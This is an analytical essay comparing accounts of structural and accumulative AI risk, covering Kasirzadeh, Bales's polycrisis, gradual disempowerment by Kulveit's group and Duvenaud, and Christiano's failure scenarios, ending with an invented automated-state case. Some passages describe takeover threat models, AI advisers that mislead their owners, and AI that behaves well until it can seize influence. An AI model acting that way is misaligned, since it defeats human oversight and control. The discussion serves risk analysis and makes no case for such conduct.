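In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor roughly map their concerns onto Kasirzadeh's distinction, but they think such risks are unlikely to be existential and that her account relies heavily on threat actors such as cyberattackers. A reader can check the second point by removing from her scenario everyone who sets out to do damage.

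| Part of the scenario | What attackers contribute | What is left without them |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Propaganda and deliberate fakes | Assistants and feeds that steer people because of how companies built them |
| Insecurity | Hacking and engineered pathogens | Documents and messages that nobody can verify |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Very little | Governments that monitor citizens, and citizens who censor themselves |
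| Economic destabilisation | Economic warfare between blocs | Job losses, concentrated wealth and unstable automated trading |
| Rights infringement | Very little | Discriminatory profiling and muted protest |
| Trigger | A cyberattack on three continents | A software bug, a trading error or a power-station failure |
| Aftermath | States and armed groups that exploit the chaos | Market collapse, riots and failing AI systems |

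Narayanan and Kapoor seem to use "threat actors" to mean hackers, terrorists and the like. The term could also cover a government that puts spyware on its opponents' phones, but they can hardly mean that, because they list mass surveillance and support for authoritarianism as systemic harms. If they do mean only hackers, terrorists and the like, they are right about the trigger and most of the insecurity, and wrong about the rest.

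The manipulation part of Kasirzadeh's scenario holds up against the objections better than it might seem to. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how influence could build up through ordinary conversations with chatbots, by repetition, persistence and feedback, without anyone intending harm. This position paper offers its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that such influence occurs in every system. It also uses Kasirzadeh's term "accumulative" for something milder. It treats accumulative risks as a category alongside existential ones that deserves equal attention, whereas for her accumulation is a way of reaching an existential catastrophe.

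The economic harms depend least on attackers. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), another position paper, ties its case to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. It argues that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI could polarise societies and cascade into what it calls catastrophic transitions. Its historical parallel is the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same parallel, and it supports their view better, because the Industrial Revolution led to exploitation and then to socialist movements in response, but not to collapse.

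Her definition requires only "a triggering event", so an accident is enough, and her chapter on systems analysis already includes three. But attackers can hit three continents at once, whereas a power station that breaks down affects its own grid and leaves other continents able to help. An accident on the scale of her cyberattack would have to spread through something the whole world shares, such as financial markets or a single AI model on which thousands of products depend. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn against relying on a single model. They compare it with the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one worm could infect machines everywhere. Attackers wrote those worms, but a bad update to a shared model could do similar damage by mistake.

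If accidental shocks tend to be smaller or more local, society must already be weaker for one of them to bring it down. The hypothesis therefore survives without attackers, but it depends more on the slow erosion, which nobody has measured. The scenario also unfolds more slowly without them. As Kapoor and Narayanan observed in May 2026, an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, but unemployment and automated profiling spread only as fast as employers and public bodies adopt it. Kasirzadeh's figure of 40% of jobs by 2040 would need much faster adoption than the normal-technology view expects.

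A slower scenario gives people more time to resist. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that worsens the harm and none that limits it. This is a fair criticism of her story of 2040, but less fair of her chart, which shows partial recoveries.

The scenario could also end without a collapse. Without the attack and its aftermath, it is a world of concentrated wealth, close surveillance and quiet citizens, which might be quite stable. If that world lasted forever, Ord would call it an unrecoverable dystopia, and Butterick's irreversible shift away from liberal democracy does not require an attack either. But Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, as she words it, requires both a trigger and a collapse, so a society that stays bad without collapsing does not meet it.

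### Bales's polycrisis

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) asks whether several harms from AI could combine into an existential catastrophe. He begins with assumptions that Narayanan and Kapoor could largely accept. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world in the coming decades, that change is quick but slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions, and that nobody builds an agent that pursues its goal without limit, like the paperclip maximiser. He also assumes that AI improves rapidly, matches or exceeds people at many tasks and becomes central to the economy, though Narayanan and Kapoor would probably question how soon that last change happens.

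Kasirzadeh makes three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms. The second is that these harms will interact, so that their combined effect, if it could be measured, would be much greater than the sum of their separate effects. The third is that the combined effect will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

He borrows Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division of harms into misuse, accidents and structural effects, and discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. Any one of these might be bearable. The WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, one of his examples, cost £92 million, which a rich country can absorb. The argument therefore depends mainly on how the harms interact, and Bales is more specific about this than Kasirzadeh. He describes four ways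 in which some harms could leave society less able to deal with others.

In one mechanism Bales describes, inequality breaks the social contract. As the gap widens, more people compete for a place in the elite, and those who fail have reason to overthrow that elite. They find support among others whom inequality has alienated, and the conflict weakens the state's ability to act. Bales draws this account from the historian Peter Turchin and from Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress*, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite for their account of inequality.

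Repeated emergencies can also exhaust a society. At its peaks, Covid-19 left the British government and health service little capacity for anything else, and communities that go through one disaster after another can become defeatist. Wealth insulates the people with the most power to act, since a hospital shutdown matters less to someone who can pay for private care. Disinformation and the speed of change can make it hard for people to agree on what the problems are.

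Bales's version answers the reservation about threat actors better than the perfect storm does, because attackers are one of several sources of strain in it. Inequality and elite inaction can arise without attackers. Exhaustion requires only frequent emergencies, which accidents can cause. Disinformation usually has someone behind it, but bewilderment at rapid change does not.

Bales's three endings also differ from Kasirzadeh's. In one, power becomes extremely concentrated. A few people, companies or countries take the gains from AI and use surveillance and automated armies to help keep control, while a divided public cannot organise the anti-monopoly policies that might have stopped them. In another, competition pushes organisations to hand more and more decisions to AI until no person is steering, which is close to what Kulveit's group calls gradual disempowerment. The third is an AI takeover.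 Bales does not defend the usual arguments for it, but he thinks a society in polycrisis would be easier to take over, because AI systems might already hold much of the power and people would be slower to notice the danger and act together. Human conquest may offer a parallel. Bales notes that some historians think the Spanish found South America easier to conquer than North America because power in South America was in fewer hands.

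Bales acknowledges that he drops his opening assumptions to reach these endings. The assumptions describe the world in which the trouble starts, and he allows the trouble to change that world. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to object to this step, since they could accept his starting point and most of his list of harms.

Bales regards his paper and Kasirzadeh's as complementary because they frame the problem differently and draw on different evidence, and he thinks that together they strengthen the case for taking such risks seriously. His sources on inequality, exhaustion and insulated elites supply what the systems analysis lacks, mechanisms that scholars have studied in real societies. But both authors look for ways things could go wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence of how often they would go wrong. Bales compares his method to that of NASA engineers, who study how a space mission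 could fail without claiming that it will. He acknowledges that harms can also cancel out, for instance when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that reduces other harms, but he sets such cases aside because he is interested in the worst scenarios.

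## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends when a shock brings society down, but the decline that Kulveit's group describes requires no collapse. The electricity stays on, the economy grows, and companies and governments work better by most measures, while what people want has less and less effect on any of it. In *Position*, a machine learning conference paper that condenses their January paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine three domains where this could happen: the economy, culture and the state.

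### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well, partly because people steer them on purpose and partly because they cannot work without people.
2. AI will become a competitive substitute for people in nearly every role, from factory work to government.
3. Organisations that replace people with AI gain an advantage over those that do not, so the replacement spreads even where most people dislike it.
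4. As institutions come to depend less on people, people lose both their deliberate influence and the influence that came from being necessary.
5. A loss of influence in one domain causes further losses in the others.
6. Past some point, people can no longer reverse the process.

The conclusion is the permanent loss of influence that Kulveit's group counts as an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, explicit control. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because those institutions depend on people's work, taxes, consent and participation. This doesn't require goodwill, since even a factory owner who despises his workers has to pay them enough to stay alive and keep coming to work.

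Duvenaud's argument relies mostly on implicit alignment. He told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people already have little deliberate control over their governments. North Koreans, he argued, would have changed their form of government long ago if they had almost any say in it, but even that regime has to feed its farmers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He would not be very frightened of a government of machines that still needed people, but would be much more frightened of a human government that did not.

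History only partly supports Duvenaud. He claims that even the worst governments kill no more than a small fraction of their population, and names Cambodia as perhaps the most extreme case. But the Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth or more of Cambodia's people, and famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans in the 1990s. A regime's need for its people seems to guarantee only that it keeps some of them alive, which is much weaker protection than citizens of rich democracies enjoy. Those citizens may owe their additional protection to elections, courts and habits that could outlast their economic usefulness, at least for a while.

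### How capable the AI has to be

Kulveit's group starts from incremental improvements in AI. Today's systems, or slightly better ones, are enough for some of the group's argument but not all of it, although the word "gradual" can suggest otherwise.

| Premise | With AI that does some of the work | With AI that does almost all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them | A claim about history, true or false without any AI | The same |
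| AI can replace people | In some roles, such as routine writing and translation | In nearly every role, including managing, governing and fighting |
| Replacing people brings an advantage | Yes, wherever the substitute is good enough | Yes, and keeping people slows the work and adds errors |
| People lose influence | Some do, while institutions still need the others | Nearly everyone does |
| Losses spread between domains | Yes, but institutions that still need people can push back | Yes, with little to stop them |
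| Nobody can reverse the loss | No, because people can still strike, retrain and vote | Possibly |

The middle column describes a world much like the one Narayanan and Kapoor fear, with heavy losses in some occupations and more power for those who own the technology. Only the last column leads to an existential catastrophe. The argument therefore requires AI to become very capable, though not necessarily quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think such AI would not make people unnecessary.

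Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, thought mass unemployment might take quite a while, because machines may have to be far better than people before people cannot find any work. He saw this as a delay, and suggested that AI could eventually do everything people do for less than the cost of feeding them, in offices and factories that companies had redesigned around machines.

### What the argument does not assume

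In this account, people can lose influence without any AI system seeking power, deceiving its owners or conspiring with other systems, and without any laboratory making a sudden leap in capability. Duvenaud (2025), in the Guardian Weekly article *Will AI make us obsolete?*, observes that most big AI laboratories have a team working out how rogue systems might escape supervision or secretly collude. Obsolescence, he writes, "wouldn't require any plots" and happens by default if AI and robotics keep improving.

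The argument does not assume that AI is misaligned in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense of acting against the intent of its developer or user. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the hours they spend on short videos, and the makers know the videos are poor, but a maker who switched to long educational films would lose the audience. If every maker had a perfectly obedient AI, the incentive would remain and they would all become better at following it. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that where institutions already reward outcomes people do not want, AI may pursue those outcomes more aggressively.

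Obedient AI could also help people foresee the trouble, which Duvenaud calls the biggest reason for hope. An assistant that serves its user's interests might warn against a bad law or a harmful habit. He gives two reasons why that might not be enough. People can all foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate against it, as may happen before a world war. Governments may also forbid assistants that are fully loyal to their users, since these would help organise a protest or even a coup. Officials might then have AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else has a restricted version.

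The argument does assume that AI keeps improving. According to Jedlička, Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted technological progress, and the table above shows how much depends on this assumption. The argument also assumes that competition is strong enough to put organisations that keep employing people at a disadvantage.

Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one where people lose influence slowly, until much of the military runs on AI and citizens have little connection to the state, and then somebody or something takes power quickly. His group wanted to show that a similar loss could happen without the quick takeover. In practice, the slow loss may matter most because it makes a sudden one easier. Bales suggests something similar about his polycrisis.

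### Christiano's whimper

The idea is older than 2025. In the 2019 post *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out to replace the picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. He described two failures. In the first, which he called "going out with a whimper", people lose control because AI is better at reaching goals that are easy to measure than ones that are hard to measure.

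Suppose Christiano wants Bob to vote for Alice. He can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work. But if he wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society Bob wants, he can't learn by trial and error, because nobody can judge the answer soon enough. Similarly, it is easier to learn by trial and error how to reduce reported crime than how to prevent crime, and how to raise people's reported satisfaction than how to help them live well. AI widens this gap by searching through an enormous number of strategies for whatever improves the measured results.

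In Christiano's story, the scores at first roughly track what people want. Companies make profits by supplying useful things, and police forces reduce complaints by dealing with crime. Eventually companies find it more profitable to manipulate customers and capture regulators, and police forces find it easier to suppress complaints. Investors own shares in very profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers merely persuade them that they have succeeded.

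For a while, people notice such problems and fix them with better measures and new restrictions. Then the system becomes too complicated for people to fix without AI, and the AI that fixes it also pursues something easy to measure. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people are getting richer and educated people disagree about whether AI is really worse than corporate lobbying. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

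Christiano's second failure, "going out with a bang", concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while good behaviour brings them more influence, and stop behaving well once people could no longer recover from a widespread breakdown. The argument by Kulveit's group does not require AI systems to seek influence.

Christiano's first scenario has a different cause from the one Kulveit's group describes. He explained under the post that he was describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI try to do what people intend, so people lose control because AI pursues the wrong measure. Kulveit's group argues that people could lose control even if every system pursued exactly what its owner wanted, because the owners and their institutions would no longer need other people.

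One commenter complained that phrases like Christiano's mislead readers into imagining a future without robot armies, and cited a Vox article as an example of this reading of the post. The commenter argued that by the time AI runs the economy, it also runs every army that matters, so people could not take back control by force. The complaint also applies to gradual disempowerment, because "without a takeover" describes how people lose influence and gives little indication of whether they could regain it by force.

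### The economy

Most people depend on wages for their share of what the economy produces. Economists point out that the number of jobs is not fixed, and that comparative advantage should let people earn some wage even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but argues that employing someone has its own costs, which can exceed the value of what the person produces. Employers would not want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it. He expects employers to come to see adults in much the same way, as unreliable and worrying to involve in anything important.

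Competition also pushes institutions to replace people with machines. A hospital that kept a human surgeon when a machine was safer would be risking its patients' lives, and Duvenaud compares the choice to letting a child operate on "take your kid to work" day. The hospital's managers could love people and want to keep them employed, and still replace the surgeon.

Lower wages then reduce people's influence as customers. Companies make what people with money will buy, so consumers have some control over what the economy produces. As wages become a smaller share of total income, companies have less reason to serve people who live on wages and more reason to serve the state, other companies and the owners of AI. People lose implicit alignment first, when employers stop needing them, and then much of their explicit control as their spending power falls.

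The effects reach the next generation through education. Governments and investors pay for schools and universities partly because skilled people are productive. If machines give a better return, that reason disappears. People who get less schooling as a result are even less able to compete with machines.

Duvenaud also expects wealth to become more unequal, because labour is the one valuable thing that nearly everyone has to sell. A person who loses all their savings today can usually start again by working. Without that option, they would have no obvious way to recover. He adds that the new wealth may be hard to reach even for people who see it coming. When he spoke in 2025, an ordinary investor who was convinced that AI was the next big thing could not buy shares directly in Anthropic or xAI because both companies were private, though nobody had planned to shut the public out.

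*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a risk management paper, contains a simplified flowchart of gradual disempowerment. In the flowchart, more capable AI leads to wider use, which pushes people out of viable jobs, and without jobs they cannot afford to survive. The paper classes the risk as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents involved. It also treats gradual and accumulative loss of control as the same thing and defines both by a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. That definition fits Kasirzadeh's account, but the account from Kulveit's group doesn't require such an event. The flowchart's last step is the weakest, because people without wages can still survive if they own enough or someone supports them, and whether anyone does depends on the state.

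### The state

A state depends on its people for taxes, soldiers, officials and consent. Each gives the public some influence over the state, and AI could weaken that influence.

Taxes are the simplest case. A government that relies on income tax does badly when its citizens are poor, idle or rebellious, while one that draws its revenue from a few AI companies can tolerate all three. Some countries already have this problem with oil, and Duvenaud compares Saudi Arabia with Norway. The Saudi government gets most of its wealth from oil and supports royal relatives in undemanding posts. Duvenaud expects that anyone who makes trouble for the crown prince would lose that support at the very least. Norway had a strong democratic government and has been able to commit, at least for now, to sharing its oil wealth.

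Norway is evidence against a strong version of the argument, because its government treats its citizens well although it could live partly on oil. But Norway still needs its people to staff the ministries and the army and to do most of the country's other work. Its example suggests that what a country is like before it becomes rich without its people's labour affects what happens afterwards. It cannot show whether good institutions would last if people were no longer needed for any work.

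Duvenaud's example about soldiers is a story from Allan Dafoe about eighteenth-century Prussia. In Dafoe's account, armies of musketeers were becoming more effective than knights and badly armed peasants, and a state needed educated citizens to form them. The elites did not want a more powerful public, but military competition forced them to educate it. Duvenaud reasons that if states developed capable citizens because they needed them, they could lose interest in those citizens once they no longer did. The story is one explanation of why Prussia built schools, and Duvenaud's conclusion is an inference from a single case.

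Soldiers also protect a government against coups. If someone claimed on the radio today to be the new president, an official could check by phoning a few soldiers. Plotters would have to persuade many commanders, any of whom might have them arrested. With an army of robots, they would need only the few people who control the software.

Officials and politicians may give up their role more willingly. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely on AI advisers much as they now rely on human ones, and thinks voters will feel better represented at first. He expects that candidates will later promise to keep people in charge or protect jobs without a workable way to do either, and that voters will then elect someone who makes the same promises more forcefully.

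People's last source of influence is their consent, which governments need partly because they need people to move about and work. Duvenaud thinks Canadian health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the government shortened them because it needed people to keep the economy running. Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine rule drove to the capital and honked their horns for weeks. In an automated economy, he says, nobody will have a big truck to protest with. The government eventually used emergency powers to clear the protest, so even the truckers had limited leverage.

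He adds that a government might actively restrict its citizens if most of them lived on a universal basic income. Campaigning for a larger payment would be their main way of getting richer, many would have time to do it every day, and the government could find the pressure intolerable. Wiblin was not convinced that rivalry between countries would be strong enough to force a government to impose such restrictions while the public still had money and a strong interest in its rights.

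Researchers also disagree about whether competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. At a 2025 conference that Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that it does, because an arms race takes money from the poor. Another participant replied with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance and still spend heavily on welfare. The effect of competition on welfare spending may therefore depend on the number of competitors.

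### Culture

Culture is the least developed part of the argument, and Duvenaud credits it to Kulveit. It starts from the idea that customs, beliefs and stories spread from person to person, and some serve people better than others. In the past, groups whose customs harmed them tended to die out, change or fall to their neighbours. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. He thinks the pressure against harmful customs has weakened because societies are richer and increasingly share one global culture.

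Until now, people have made all culture, passed it on and chosen which parts to keep. AI can take over each of those activities. It can write books and films, and people increasingly get their information through it, so a chatbot's framing of a controversial question may become the default. AI systems may also come to exchange ideas mainly with one another, and ideas that hardly anyone believes could then spread widely.

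Duvenaud gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and meant to retire GPT-4o, an older model to which many users had become intensely attached. The outcry was so strong that the company kept GPT-4o available. Wiblin asked how this amounted to disempowerment, and Duvenaud conceded that it did not in itself, since people had asked for something and got it. But he took it as a sign that people will campaign to give resources to AI systems, out of affection or a belief that the systems deserve them.

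The researcher Tom Davidson objected that people will still shape culture as long as they have money to spend, because AI will make what they want to buy. On this view, cultural disempowerment results from economic disempowerment and is not a separate danger. Duvenaud largely accepts the point about purchases. He thinks there may always be a profitable trade in culture for people, but that it will be a small niche beside a much larger and faster exchange between machines. Davidson's objection also leaves out the effect of culture on voters, who could be persuaded to give up their influence while they still had some.

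### How the losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three declines reinforce one another because economic power shapes politics and the stories people hear, and cultural changes affect how people spend and vote.

Falling wages shrink income tax revenue, which gives the government less reason to care about workers just as more of them come to depend on its payments. It may then redistribute less, leaving them with less to spend. Companies that no longer sell to the public have less reason to make films or news for it. A law that reserved jobs or income for people could become impossible to pass if the public comes to see special protection for people as a prejudice, like a preference for one's own race. Duvenaud considers this possible, and the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* discusses the related idea that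 aligning AI with people may become unpopular.

People often use one institution to correct another, for instance by voting for a party that will tax the companies. This becomes harder if people are losing influence as voters, earners and persuaders at the same time, though whether it would eventually become impossible is a separate dispute. Keeping influence in one area can also help people keep it in another, since a state that still answered to its voters could support their incomes and so their influence as customers.

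In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not simply change their minds later. He imagined them delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". They would have no other way of getting the work done, and together the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from going back. He added that almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back, counting the AI systems. Kulveit's group does not need this last point, which assumes that the systems have wishes of their own, because having no other way to do the work could be enough to keep people from going back.

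### What people would lose

Duvenaud explains losing influence through two groups that once had a great deal of it. One is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution. Its members could see what was happening and often knew the entrepreneurs, but they mostly had no part in the huge new source of wealth that grew up around them. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer.

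His other example is the English monarchy. Kings once held nearly all the power, but over time the important discussions and decisions moved to Parliament and the press, and the king became a figurehead with a small share of the country's wealth. Duvenaud uses this to answer the objection that people will be safe because they will own the AI. If owners produce nothing, make no decisions and do not understand the business, others may not feel bound to respect their property.

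The two cases support different parts of the argument. The aristocracy declined in relative terms without any plot against it, which is how Kulveit's group expects people to lose influence. Kings lost power to rivals who wanted it, and they noticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, had him beheaded in 1649, and accepted a replacement for James II after he fled in 1688. The monarchy shows what it is like to keep a title after losing power, but it is poor evidence that such a loss can happen without anyone intending it. Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive account of why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever, and calls this one of the vaguer parts of the story.

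Both groups lost influence relative to others, but kings at least remained very comfortable. With AI, people could likewise suffer a relative loss, in which their share of income and power shrinks as an economy run by machines grows, or an absolute loss, in which their lives get worse. Duvenaud expects the relative loss to come long before the absolute one. Most goods and services would become cheaper and better, and people could live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grew without them.

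The danger to people's welfare comes later, when growth is limited by a shortage of something basic, perhaps land or energy. Duvenaud imagines a family living contentedly on an acre of land. Others begin to see this as a scandalous waste, because the same sunlight and space could support millions of artificial minds that seem more deserving. The family might lose its land without a direct attack. People already defend property taxes because they push older owners out of houses larger than they need, and a similar tax could price the family off its acre.

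Wiblin objected that people would surely have secured a share of the Earth by then, and that the rest of the universe would offer machines far more room. Duvenaud asked who would sign the agreement on the machines' behalf. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle next to a growing city. A single government that valued monkeys could protect the forest, he said, but without one, somebody would eventually live next door and want the last piece of land.

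Kulveit's group argues that the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and that human extinction could plausibly follow because people need substantial resources to flourish. Permanent loss of influence alone would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if it destroyed humanity's potential, even if people lived comfortably. Extinction would also require that resources become scarce and that nobody protects the human share.

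How bad the relative loss is also depends on what one values. Duvenaud puts the chance of disaster by 2100 at something like 70% to 80%, counting sudden takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment. By disaster he means the loss of almost everything he values. He says his estimate would probably be only 5% or 10% if he thought that whatever beings won the competition were valuable in themselves. In the good futures he can imagine, people have handed most decisions to AI and would, if asked, approve of how it had made them.

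## Where the two views agree, and where they only use the same words

Job losses, surveillance and weakened democracy appear in the normal-technology essay, in Kasirzadeh's scenario and in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But people can name the same harm while disagreeing about what causes it and where it leads, and they can use the same word with different meanings. A reader who compared only the lists of harms might therefore miss these differences and conclude that the three accounts differ mainly in tone. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that differences in vocabulary between worldviews can be pernicious because they may hide assumptions, but a shared vocabulary can also hide them.

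### Five levels of comparison

| | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Inequality, job losses in some occupations, surveillance, democratic decline | Much the same, plus cyberattacks and engineered pathogens | Loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| Cause | People and organisations using AI for their own interests | Harms that interact and wear down society's resilience | Competition that rewards replacing people |
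| Must an AI have goals of its own? | No | No | No |
| Endpoint | Serious damage, probably not existential | A shock, then irreversible collapse | Permanent loss of influence while institutions keep running |
| Remedy | Resilience, competition and wide access to AI | Watching for early signs of instability | Measuring human influence, limiting AI's role, strengthening democracy |

**Harms.** Narayanan and Kapoor's list of eleven harms does not include people's gradual loss of influence over their societies, which is the main worry of Kulveit and colleagues. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services, but whose citizens have less and less say in what it does. Their cultural example is the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and build stronger ties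 between tribes, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole could flourish and become marginal in the same way. Someone checking for the eleven harms might find few of them in such a world.

The two views' explanations of what causes structural risk sound almost identical. Narayanan and Kapoor blame "people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests", and Kulveit's group blames "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". They differ on whether anyone can change the incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to do so, as they did with the steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies that once competed by neglecting safety. Kulveit's group thinks competition also weakens the regulators, because a state that holds back falls behind the others.

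Kulveit's group adds a cause that slow adoption does little to prevent. Companies and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, which may be long before AI can. Such expectations can spread in a few months, even though diffusion may take decades. In a possible example from Butterick, a technology company's shares rose by nearly 25% in early 2026 after its chief executive laid off 40% of the staff and attributed the decision to AI. Butterick does not claim that AI could already do their work.

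Both views hold that AI can cause harm without having harmful goals of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as merely amplifying existing instabilities, and Kulveit's group says the trouble need not come from "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". The agreement weakens in the later stages of the Kulveit group's scenario, where AI systems outbid people for land and energy and some effectively own themselves. An AI that holds property is hard to describe as a tool, even if it has no goals of its own.

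Jedlička treats Kasirzadeh's account as a scenario of gradual disempowerment, but its predictions differ from those of Kulveit's group. Many years of growth and public order would be evidence against Kasirzadeh's claim that resilience is wearing away. They would be only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment as Kulveit's group describes it, because the group expects substantial growth and thinks that apparent prosperity could hide the shift in power. This makes gradual disempowerment harder to test.

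Both Narayanan and Kapoor and Kulveit's group would tax AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to redistribute the benefits of AI, compensate people who lose out and consider using the tax to fund journalism and the arts. Kulveit's group would also use the money to pay for human participation in important sectors, so that institutions continue to depend on people. It warns that redistribution alone moves the problem elsewhere, because citizens who live on state payments depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. The two sides could therefore support the same tax and still disagree about whether it had solved the problem.

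### Two senses of "concentration of power"

When Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among the systemic risks, they mean power ending up with a few people. They worry about a company whose AI agent runs almost every consumer device, and about rules that would leave only a handful of companies able to build powerful models.

Kulveit's group observes that the existing debate often focuses on that danger, and asks readers to also consider that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems at the expense of people in general. The group doubts that close oversight would prevent this, because AI labour may be too fast, extensive and complex for people to follow. The owners of an automated company might then keep their shares and board seats while directing very little.

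Most of the other writers mean power concentrating among a few people, including Kasirzadeh in her scenario of 2040 and Zwetsloot and Dafoe in their discussion of monopoly. Butterick does too, but he thinks the result could be irreversible, so this danger is not necessarily milder than power leaving human hands. Bales separates the two dangers by giving each its own ending. Duvenaud discusses both. His robot army gives power to the few people who control it, while his figurehead king keeps his title after the decisions have moved elsewhere.

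Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk is whether replacing one decision-maker would change the outcome, and it helps to distinguish power held by a few people from power no longer held by humans. When a few people hold power, the public at least knows whom to vote out, tax or sue. Once humans no longer hold it, a new minister or chief executive takes over an organisation that runs without them and that they do not understand.

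The distinction also matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond to a monopoly by encouraging competitors, but Kulveit's group argues that competition pushes people out of their roles. Having ten AI suppliers instead of two would leave each with less power over its customers, but it would probably also make AI cheaper and replace people faster. A state strong enough to forbid that replacement would itself have gathered a good deal of power.

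One danger can lead to the other. Kulveit's group notes that AI officials would appeal to rulers because, if successfully controlled, they would not build their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. A ruler who replaced human officials with AI would need fewer allies, so power would be held by fewer people. The ruler would also come to depend on systems that no ally could run or explain.

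Narayanan and Kapoor consider the possibility that AI systems gain power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think the way to prevent a loss of control is to stop capable systems from acquiring power. They warn against large "AI organizations" that a developer would run alongside ordinary ones, because such designs give AI more autonomy and resources. People could decide against these designs, whereas Kulveit's group describes a loss of control that could happen even if every system is kept within its assigned task.

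"Control" and "alignment" cause similar confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say people are in control when people and organisations can direct, check and stop AI systems. Kulveit's group asks whether people in general can influence the organisations. A tax office that fully controls its software meets Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, but it may still ignore taxpayers. Narayanan and Kapoor apply "misaligned" only to AI systems, whereas Kulveit's group also applies it to a whole economy or state that stops giving people what they want.

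### An invented case: the automated state

The following case is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A democracy automates its tax office, benefits decisions and policing over fifteen years, buying the systems from two suppliers. Neither supplier is plotting anything, and the systems do what officials ask. Wages shrink as a share of national income, so the state gets less of its revenue from wages and more from the profits of AI companies, chiefly the two suppliers.

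| | Start | Year 5 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxes on wages | 60% | 52% | 25% |
| Revenue from taxes on AI companies | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| Revenue from other sources | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Benefits decisions that no official reviews | 10% | 60% | 97% |
| Tax officials | 20,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Police officers | 30,000 | 27,000 | 9,000 |

The starting point is not extreme. Butterick reports that in 2023 the US government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes, although some income tax falls on investments. The case assumes a faster pace than Narayanan and Kapoor would expect for work in which mistakes hurt people, so that we can see what else divides the two sides.

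At year 5, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably see a government modernising with the usual mistakes. They criticise New York City for an inadequately tested chatbot that told businesses to break the law. They also criticise governments that move too slowly, because people then take their tax and welfare questions to private chatbots that are less accountable. The unreviewed benefits decisions would not alarm them in themselves, because they think a person who must approve every decision tends to approve them without checking. They prefer audits, monitoring and ways to reverse an error. They would worry more about having only two suppliers, because a fault in one system could stop payments to a large part of the population.

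Kulveit's group could accept all of this and add that there are now 11,000 fewer police officers and tax officials who could refuse an order or use their judgement. But wages still provide more than half of the revenue, so a government that ruined its workers would also ruin its own finances. At this stage the two sides could sign the same audit report and support the same appeals office.

By year 15, Narayanan and Kapoor would find much to condemn. Taxes on AI companies supply 45% of the revenue, and two of those companies run much of the machinery of government, so they can gain leverage by threatening to leave. The government can watch everyone. These are concentration of power and mass surveillance in the essay's sense, and probably democratic backsliding as well. The obvious remedies are to bring in rival suppliers, rebuild the state's own expertise and protect the press.

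Butterick gives Venezuela as a precedent for such a decline without AI. The country was a stable liberal democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. Voters elected Hugo Chávez president in 1998, and he spent oil revenue on popular social programmes and used the resulting support to end term limits and take control of the courts. Identifiable people caused this decline, and they might have failed.

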